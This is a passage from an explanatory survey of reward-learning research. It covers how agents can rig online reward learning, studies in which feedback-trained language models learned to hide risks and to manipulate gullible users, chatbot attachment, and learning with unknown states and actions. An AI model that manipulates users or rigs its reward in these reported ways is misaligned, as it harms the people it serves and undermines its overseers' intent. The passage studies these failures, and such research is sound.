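Carroll and colleagues prove that, under real-time reward, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal in one simple class of problems. In this class, the person has two possible states of mind, chance plays no part, and the change is irreversible. The only other condition is that the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by some margin. Influence can therefore be optimal simply because the changed person is easier to satisfy, even if the system isn't specifically rewarded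 for changing people.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

The agent can cause a related problem even if nobody's preferences change, when it learns its reward and pursues it at the same time. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A successful banker earns a reward of 10 and a successful doctor earns 1. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents would say:

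| What the child knows about the parents | Type of learning process |
| --- | --- |
| they agree, but the child doesn't know on what | uninfluenceable |
| each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

A reward-learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's experience is only evidence about those facts. For example, if a child's parents agree, the child can find out what both think by asking either one. An assistance game with constant preferences is also uninfluenceable, because the robot can learn about the person's reward but can't change it.

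A process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. This must hold at every stage, given what has happened so far. With independent parents, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either one, so neither choice favours banking. But the process is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

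Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average rewards and therefore the same best behaviour. But an agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is then rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. White has an even chance of being the rewarded side whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses it, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

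Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. Return to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

| Choice | Reward if banking is right | Reward if medicine is right | Answer | Reward the child counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ask the mother | 9 | 0 | "banker" | 9 |
| ask the father | 10 | 1 | "doctor" | 1 |

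Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 under one standard with 1 under the other. It gives up a point for certain in order to be judged as a banker. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the agent does.

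The agent may also avoid learning which reward applies. In a grid version trained with Q-learning, each move reduces the total reward by 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked a parent counts half of the banker reward and half of the doctor reward. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent went for the banker's money without asking. It valued this outcome at 4.9, but under the doctor reward it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

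Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody *would* have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In Bob's case, this resembles natural-shifts reward and has the same drawback, because the system could not help Diana come to enjoy exercise unless her unassisted self would approve. The agent must also work out what would have happened without it.

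The remedy conflicts with the hope of correcting an agent while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify during that time will almost certainly be riggable. That would apply to the reward that Silver and Sutton want to adjust according to users' reports.

### Evidence from users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training can produce such influence. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. A user who goes ahead enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

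In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit. Only 2% of them were gullible enough to reward it for agreeing. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. It learned this even though each conversation had only one turn. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Language models played all the users, and the researchers admit that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can produce when feedback is exploitable, but don't measure how often real feedback is exploitable.

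*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI can change real people. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers randomly varied how strongly it tried to build a relationship. Users at first rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided relationships, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, users became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers found no discernible benefit to users' mental or social health over the four weeks.

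People came to enjoy these chatbots less while growing more attached to them. A developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate how much users like this behaviour in the long run, and one who trained on attachment would reward the chatbot for making users attached. The researchers set the chatbot's behaviour directly, so the experiment doesn't show that training on either signal would produce it. *PRISM-X* (2026) provides partial evidence for that link. It found that tuning models on people's immediate preferences amplifies the traits that win approval, though it didn't measure long-term effects.

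In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved more often than usual of those with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

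These are observations, so they can't establish how much the model changed anyone. Regret is also an incomplete measure, because a person complains only if some of their earlier standards survive; influenced Bob, for example, would have given the system a good rating.

Studies that follow users over time could help, but *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that there is little evidence on how personalised language models affect people, and that earlier work often covered only short periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting data on how users' preferences and skills change and using it as constraints or rewards in training. By Carroll and colleagues' analysis, long-term rewards could reveal harm that immediate ratings miss, but they would also give a model more time to gain reward by changing its users. Using the measurements only as constraints seems safer, although a model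 could still learn to influence aspects of users that the measurements don't cover.

### Choosing without a theory

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what they owe to someone's past and future selves. A good friend might nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. This suggests that acceptable help is possible, but a system trained by reinforcement learning, unlike a friend, can refine its advice over millions of conversations to raise a score.

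They also argue that ignoring the problem is itself a choice. A developer who assumes constant preferences still collects clicks or ratings at a particular moment, and so gives authority to the preferences the user has at that moment. This is a poor choice for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this point in *Constructive Alignment*, where they regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. (This is slightly overstated. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second if another policy would be better for some version of the person and no worse for any.) They propose a system that maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term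 wants and deeper values. Another, "reflective endorsement", caps how much the person, looking back at the end, would object to the whole course of events.

Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, who is a contented conspiracy theorist by the time he looks back. Protecting him would take the further limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs that Kanwal and Tran propose. Their proposal is an untested sketch, and each limit requires measuring some part of a person's mental state and setting a threshold for it. Whoever sets the thresholds must still decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

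## How can an agent learn when some states and actions are unknown at the start?

Even when an owner's preferences never change, a robot can fail the owner because its model lacks a state or action that matters to them. Researchers have therefore studied agents that don't know every state and action at the start. Such an agent can search for what is missing, learn about it from an expert, or add new states as it encounters them. In each case, it then needs a source of reward for what it discovers.

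### Searching for missing actions

Halpern and colleagues extend the MDP to an MDP with unawareness. The agent begins with only some of the possible actions but knows that there may be others. Otherwise, it would have no reason to look for more. It looks by taking an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. For a beginner at a video game, exploring could mean pressing unfamiliar keys. For a chess player it means thinking, which takes time, so exploring can have its own reward or penalty.

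The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance of finding a new action on try t if j actions are missing and all earlier tries have failed. How it changes with t depends on the kind of search. It rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each failed try rules out a spot. It stays constant when someone tests random combinations of keys. It can fall when someone looks for a proof, because they may take each failure as a sign that no proof exists.

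If it falls too fast, the agent may search forever and find nothing. Suppose one action is missing and the chance of finding it on try t is 1/(t + 1)², which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that the first t tries all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

Each factor equals t/(t + 1) times (t + 2)/(t + 1), so most terms cancel when the factors are multiplied. The product stays above 1/2 however long the agent searches. If the agent's known action gives a reward of 1 per step and the missing one gives 3, no algorithm can have an expected reward above 2 per step. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it gives.

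If the agent has a 1/(t + 1) chance of finding the action on try t, the probability that its first t tries all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × t/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1). This approaches 0 as t grows, so the agent eventually finds the action with probability 1.

| Chance of success on try t | Still missing after 10 tries | Still missing after 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 every time | 35% | practically 0 |
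| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.05% |

Halpern and colleagues prove that whether an agent can learn to behave nearly optimally depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, provided that no single try is certain to succeed and that a missing action could beat the known ones. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, can guarantee it. For example, the probabilities 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.645, while the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, though slowly.

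The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. The agent can learn in polynomial time if the sum after T tries is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂. A chance of 1/(t + 1) just meets this condition.

### How URMAX decides when to stop looking

URMAX builds on RMAX, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz for agents that know all their actions. An RMAX agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a state leads to the highest possible reward forever. It therefore seeks out unfamiliar actions, and either earns a high reward or learns something. After enough tries, it replaces the assumption with the transition frequencies and rewards it has observed.

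URMAX adds the explore action and limits how many times the agent can use it in each state. The limit is the number of tries at which the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is a bound on the number of states and δ is the chance of failure the designer will accept. Once the agent reaches the limit in a state, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent never explores in that state again.

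For a robot with two states and a δ of 0.05, the probabilities must add up to 5.08. A constant chance of 0.1 reaches that total in 51 tries, and a chance of 1/(t + 1) reaches it in 243. If the sum grew only like ln(ln T + 1), the robot could still learn in theory, but it would need about 10^69 tries.

URMAX doesn't need to know the number of states and actions or the maximum reward. It starts with low guesses, raises them round by round, and starts again whenever it finds more than it guessed. But it does need to know the discovery probabilities. This seems to me the weakest part of the theory, because an agent that has no idea what it is missing must still know how its chances of discovery change with each attempt. A robot that believed its chance of finding a hidden action on attempt t was 1/(t + 1), when it was really 1/(t + 1)², would stop after 243 failures, confident that nothing was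 left, and would have had a 50% chance of missing the action.

The theorems also assume that having more missing actions never makes it harder to find one. Without this assumption, failed searches can be uninformative. Suppose the chance of finding an action on the t-th search is 1/(t + j), where j is the number of missing actions. The probability that the first 100 searches all fail is then about 1% when one action is missing and 90% when 900 are. The agent can't tell whether few or many actions are still missing unless somebody gives it an upper limit on the number of actions.

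An MDP with unawareness already has a reward for every action, including those the agent hasn't found, and the agent learns each reward by playing the action. Suppose the cleaning robot discovers the stiff brush that ruins rugs. URMAX first assumes the brush is the best possible action and has the robot use it repeatedly to test that assumption. For two states and a tolerated loss of 0.1 per step, the formula in the proof requires about 14 million tries of each action in each state. A practical version would need far fewer, but optimism about untried actions is a bad policy when the first try can do permanent damage. And if the designer's rule gives a reward of 1 for any clean floor, the tries will only confirm that the brush earns a high reward, even though it ruins rugs.

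### Learning to walk backwards

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) used URMAX to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. The robot was 45 cm tall, had 20 joints and stood in the middle of a round arena. Its reward for each action was the distance it gained from the centre.

An action was a sequence of four joint settings that lasted about half a second. With three possible positions for each of the six most important leg joints, there were (3⁶)⁴ such sequences, or about 282 billion. Most of them made the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues called a sequence useful if it moved the robot and left it standing, and treated the robot as unaware of the useful ones until it had found them. Each version of the search ran once, for 24 hours:

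| Search | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best average gain per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| random, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| with hints from a person | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The hints were a rough order of leg movements, a ready-made action for standing up, and the tip that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The person also chose ten positions for each ankle, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of finer ankle control. Bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

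The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. A simpler program that repeated each useful action found only one, and it was more than ten times slower. The best gait went backwards, which nobody had planned, but a reward for distance is the same in either direction.

The robot was "unaware" only in a rather weak sense. The designers had listed every joint and position, so each search space already contained every gait the search could find, and the robot hadn't learned which combinations were good. A search like this can find a new way to move a leg, but it can't find anything that the list of joint positions can't describe. Halpern and colleagues give the same kind of example when they argue that their condition often holds in practice. It holds whenever the agent tests random members of a finite set of potential actions that somebody understands.

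A teacher can make the search much shorter. Rong and colleagues prove that a brute-force search takes time that depends on the number of potential actions, but if a teacher guarantees some minimum chance of success on every try, the time depends only on the number of useful actions.

### The fungus on the barley farm

Some discoveries require more than a faster search. In the main example from Innes and colleagues, an agent has grown barley for several seasons and thinks it knows the best grain and fertiliser. Then many of the crops come out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent could have kept planting barley for years without thinking of a fungus. It now has to add fungus to its model and fungicide to its actions, and learn how much fungus matters.

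The agent keeps its model in a decision network, a diagram with one node for the reward and one for each variable, such as rainfall, grain or yield. Arrows run from each variable to whatever it directly influences, and a table gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of influences. At first, only yield and protein directly influence the reward in the agent's model, but in the true network bad publicity and fungus do too. Each new yes-or-no variable the expert mentions doubles the number of states.

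New variables enter through a conversation in a formal language:

| Situation | What the expert or agent says | What the agent can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the agent has made poor choices for a while | expert: applying pesticide would have been better | a new action |
| two pieces of advice conflict, though conditions looked the same | agent: what was different? expert: the temperature was high | a new variable to check before acting |
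| two harvests had the same yield and protein but different rewards | agent: what else do I care about? expert: bad publicity | a new variable in the reward |
| the agent can't work out what a variable affects | agent: what does temperature affect? expert: the risk of weeds | a new arrow, and perhaps a new variable |

The conflict in the second row arises because the expert sees more than the agent. The expert says that pesticide would have been better "in those circumstances", which might include a plague of insects. An agent with no variable for insects treats the advice as applying to every season with the same soil and rainfall, until later advice contradicts it.

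The expert may use only one new term per message. This limit keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible diagrams grows very quickly as variables are added. It also resembles ordinary teaching, where people rarely list everything they know in advance but can often say what went wrong in a particular case.

### Who says what the fungus costs?

The agent learns which variables matter from the expert and how much they matter from its harvests. After each message, it looks for a reward function that fits all the rewards it has received so far. It assigns 0 to any combination of variable values it has no evidence about. If advice implies that a combination would earn more than a reward the agent has already received, the agent assigns it that reward plus 0.1.

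Whether 0 is a cautious guess depends on the range of possible rewards. In most of Innes and colleagues' tests, rewards ran from 0 to 50, so 0 was the worst possible. If a robot's owner would score a ruined rug at −20, a guess of 0 would be optimistic.

The agent discovers that its model of the reward is missing something only when the rewards it receives look inconsistent. Suppose a cleaning robot has always received a reward of 1 for a clean floor, but receives −20 once the rug is ruined. The floor alone can't explain the difference, so the robot asks what else matters and learns about rugs. But if the designer forgot to include rugs in the reward, the robot still receives 1 and has no reason to ask. The expert could volunteer that mopping would have been better, but the robot would then conclude that mopping can bring a reward above 1, and would wait for a reward that never comes. The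 method can therefore fill in what the agent doesn't know about the reward, but it relies on the designer having included everything that matters.

### Keeping old lessons

The agent follows two principles when it changes its network. Minimality means adding a variable or an arrow only when the evidence requires it. Conservativity means keeping as much as possible of what the agent has already learned.

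Conservativity requires extra steps because an agent that has just learned about temperature has no temperature readings for past seasons. It therefore discards its counts from old harvests but keeps the probabilities it inferred from them, giving those probabilities about as much weight as 20 harvests. New arrows start with a low probability of 0.1.

Innes and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and over two million states. The agent started with two of the variables and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, which could be decisions or messages. The table gives the average reward per decision that it was still losing at the end, for the problems on which the standard version did best and worst:

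| Agent | Loss, best problem | Loss, worst problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ignores anything unforeseen | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| standard version, with expert | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| with expert, but forgets old probabilities | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| with expert, but without minimality | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Without minimality, the program ran out of time or memory in at least 70% of runs, which explains much of its loss. The version given all the variables at once had the best results but took three to eight times as long to compute as the standard one.

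The gain over the whole learning period was much smaller than it appears from the table. On the best problem, the standard agent collected a total reward of 70,043, and the one that ignored everything unforeseen collected 69,541, a difference of 0.7%. Each message from the expert also used up a turn in which the agent could have earned reward. An expert who interrupted at almost every mistake sent up to 15 times as many messages, and the total reward fell to 48,726. This kind of learning would most benefit an agent that will operate for a long time.

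On the barley farm, the agent reached a nearly optimal policy, while the agent that ignored anything unforeseen soon stopped improving. In one run, the final network still had no variables for weeds or infestation. The agent made up for this by adding an arrow directly from the number of insects to the yield.

### Coffee, umbrellas and a patient expert

The barley agent makes one decision per season, and the seasons are independent. Innes and Lascarides extended the method to tasks with many steps. In one test, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. At first it knows only how to move and whether the owner has coffee. In another, a factory agent with 14 actions to discover or master initially treats joining two parts as its only goal, but the reward also depends on making products of the quality that customers want.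 In both tests, the agent came close to the best policy and learned faster when it kept its old estimates after each discovery.

Here a newly discovered variable doesn't change the value of any state at first. A robot that has just learned the word "rug" values a clean floor at 10 whether or not the rug is ruined, until it receives different rewards in the two cases.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. The proof requires that the best policy always eventually finishes the task and that every variable affects the best choice in at least some situations. A patient expert typically never told the coffee robot about the umbrella, because the robot's policy was already within the expert's tolerance.

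All these results assume that the expert is always truthful and knows the complete problem, including the best action in every state. In the experiments, the expert was a program with this knowledge. The results also assume that the agent can observe anything once the expert has named it, so a robot that hears the word "rug" can immediately recognise one. The theorem depends on these assumptions, but they move the known-domain assumption from the agent to the expert instead of removing it. If the neighbour had never heard of the fungus either, the farm would have kept producing deformed barley. Innes and colleagues plan to allow for experts who make mistakes, which would help, but an expert who is unaware of something poses a different problem.

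### Starting from the average

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, keep the list of actions fixed and let the set of states grow. They compare the agent to a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then reaches a place it didn't know existed. Since the agent knows nothing about the new state, the program starts that state at the average value of the states the agent already knows. The agent then learns as usual from rewards that come from the environment. If the cleaning robot knew two states worth 10 and 9.76, any new state would start at 9.88.

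The underlying algorithm is a form of Q-learning that keeps an optimistic estimate for each action and picks the action with the highest one. The proof requires that these estimates are never lower than the true values. An average over the known states is a high enough estimate for a new state only if the new state is no better than average. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland" condition, under which, with high probability, at every stage, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average of the known ones.

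This assumption is stronger than it looks, because an average can't exceed the highest value that goes into it. Whenever the condition holds, the agent can discover new states, but none better than the best one it already knows. The cleaning robot breaks the condition if it starts on a dirty floor and knows no other state. When it first succeeds, it discovers a clean floor worth 10, while the average so far is 9.76.

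Zhu and colleagues defend the condition by describing exploration as high-risk and high-gain, where valuable places exist but are hard to find. That may be reasonable for a spacecraft leaving a comfortable planet, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that starts somewhere bad, which has the most to gain from exploring. If the condition fails, the agent may underrate a good new state and stop going there.

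They also assume that every action, in every state, has some minimum chance of leading to any other state in a single step. On a spacecraft that met this condition, any button could take the crew to any planet. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps each and a δ of 0.05, the minimum is about 0.4%, so there can be at most 244 states. The agent will then, with high probability, come across a given state within the first 100 episodes.

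Under these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The loss per episode therefore shrinks towards 0. The first two terms are the bound for the same kind of algorithm when it knows all the states, and the third is the price of unawareness.

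Zhu and colleagues say that their bound matches the best existing ones, but this requires H to be at most A/S, which means at least H times as many actions as states. Most familiar problems have more states than actions. The textbook game with monsters and a repair station has 250 states and four actions, and in episodes of 20 steps the third term would be about 35 times the first. These are upper limits, so the real loss could be much smaller, but the main text reports no experiments that measure it.

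Zhu and colleagues also say their mathematical model of the problem is the first and call the problem "completely untouched" in reinforcement learning, but both claims are wrong. Halpern and colleagues published a formal model in which the agent starts with only some of the states and actions 15 years before Zhu and colleagues did, and Innes and Lascarides published theirs six years before. Zhu and colleagues cite neither. Even RMAX allows for states that the agent discovers along the way. Zhu and colleagues made a narrower contribution, consisting of the rule for starting values and a regret bound for a growing set of states.

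### What is a ruined rug worth?

The methods make very different first guesses about a clean floor with a ruined rug:

| Method | What can be new | First guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URMAX | actions and states | a value of 10, the highest possible |
| expert, single decisions | actions and variables | a reward of 0 |
| expert, many steps | actions and variables | a value of 10, as for any clean floor |
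| growing awareness | states | a value of 9.88, the average |

These guesses only keep the learning going, and experience then moves each one towards what the reward function gives, whether or not that function includes a penalty for the rug. So these methods relax the known-domain assumption for the agent, but they all keep the fixed-goal assumption and assume that the reward function already covers things the agent hasn't been told about.

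### Evidence that should have been impossible

An agent may also have to give up a belief it was certain of. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this because a possibility with probability 0 stays at 0, as rewards missing from the prior did in inverse reward design. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study this problem for an agent with the wrong causal model.

One example from Halpern, Piermont and Vierø is the story of a British governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed the snakes for the money, some escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor had been sure that the bounty would reduce the number, so he could not update his beliefs in the ordinary way. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø give such an agent fallback beliefs, one set for each group of causal models that might remain consistent with the evidence. Suppose the governor's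 fallback beliefs are 70% that people are breeding cobras and 30% that snakes are moving in from the countryside, and that such an increase has a 90% probability if people are breeding them and 30% if snakes are moving in. Ordinary updating then raises the probability of breeding to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%.

The governor need not have thought of breeding beforehand, because his fallback beliefs are part of the analyst's description of how he would react. But the analyst must have thought of it, since the variables and possible models are fixed from the start. The theory describes how a surprised agent changes its mind, but doesn't explain where new ideas come from. Because utility is one of the model's variables, an unexpected utility could also change the agent's beliefs about what matters to it.

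Some mistaken beliefs never lead to a surprise. In another example from Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, an imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The tribe never skips a day, and the sun always rises. They call this a steady state because the best action under the agent's beliefs only produces evidence that fits those beliefs. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for every clean floor is in much the same position if it thinks its owner cares only about dirt.

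### Games without instructions

General-purpose AI models have recently become much better at working out unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) tests this with small games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. At launch, people could solve all the games while the leading models scored below 1%, but newer models score far higher.

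These models were trained on text about fungus, rugs and almost everything else people write about, so they lack far fewer concepts than the farmer or the cleaning robot. They can often suggest what might be missing without a search or an expert. But the designers of each game chose its goal in advance, and the player's task is to uncover it. An owner who has never thought about rugs may have no such goal for the robot to find, and would first have to decide how much the rug is worth.
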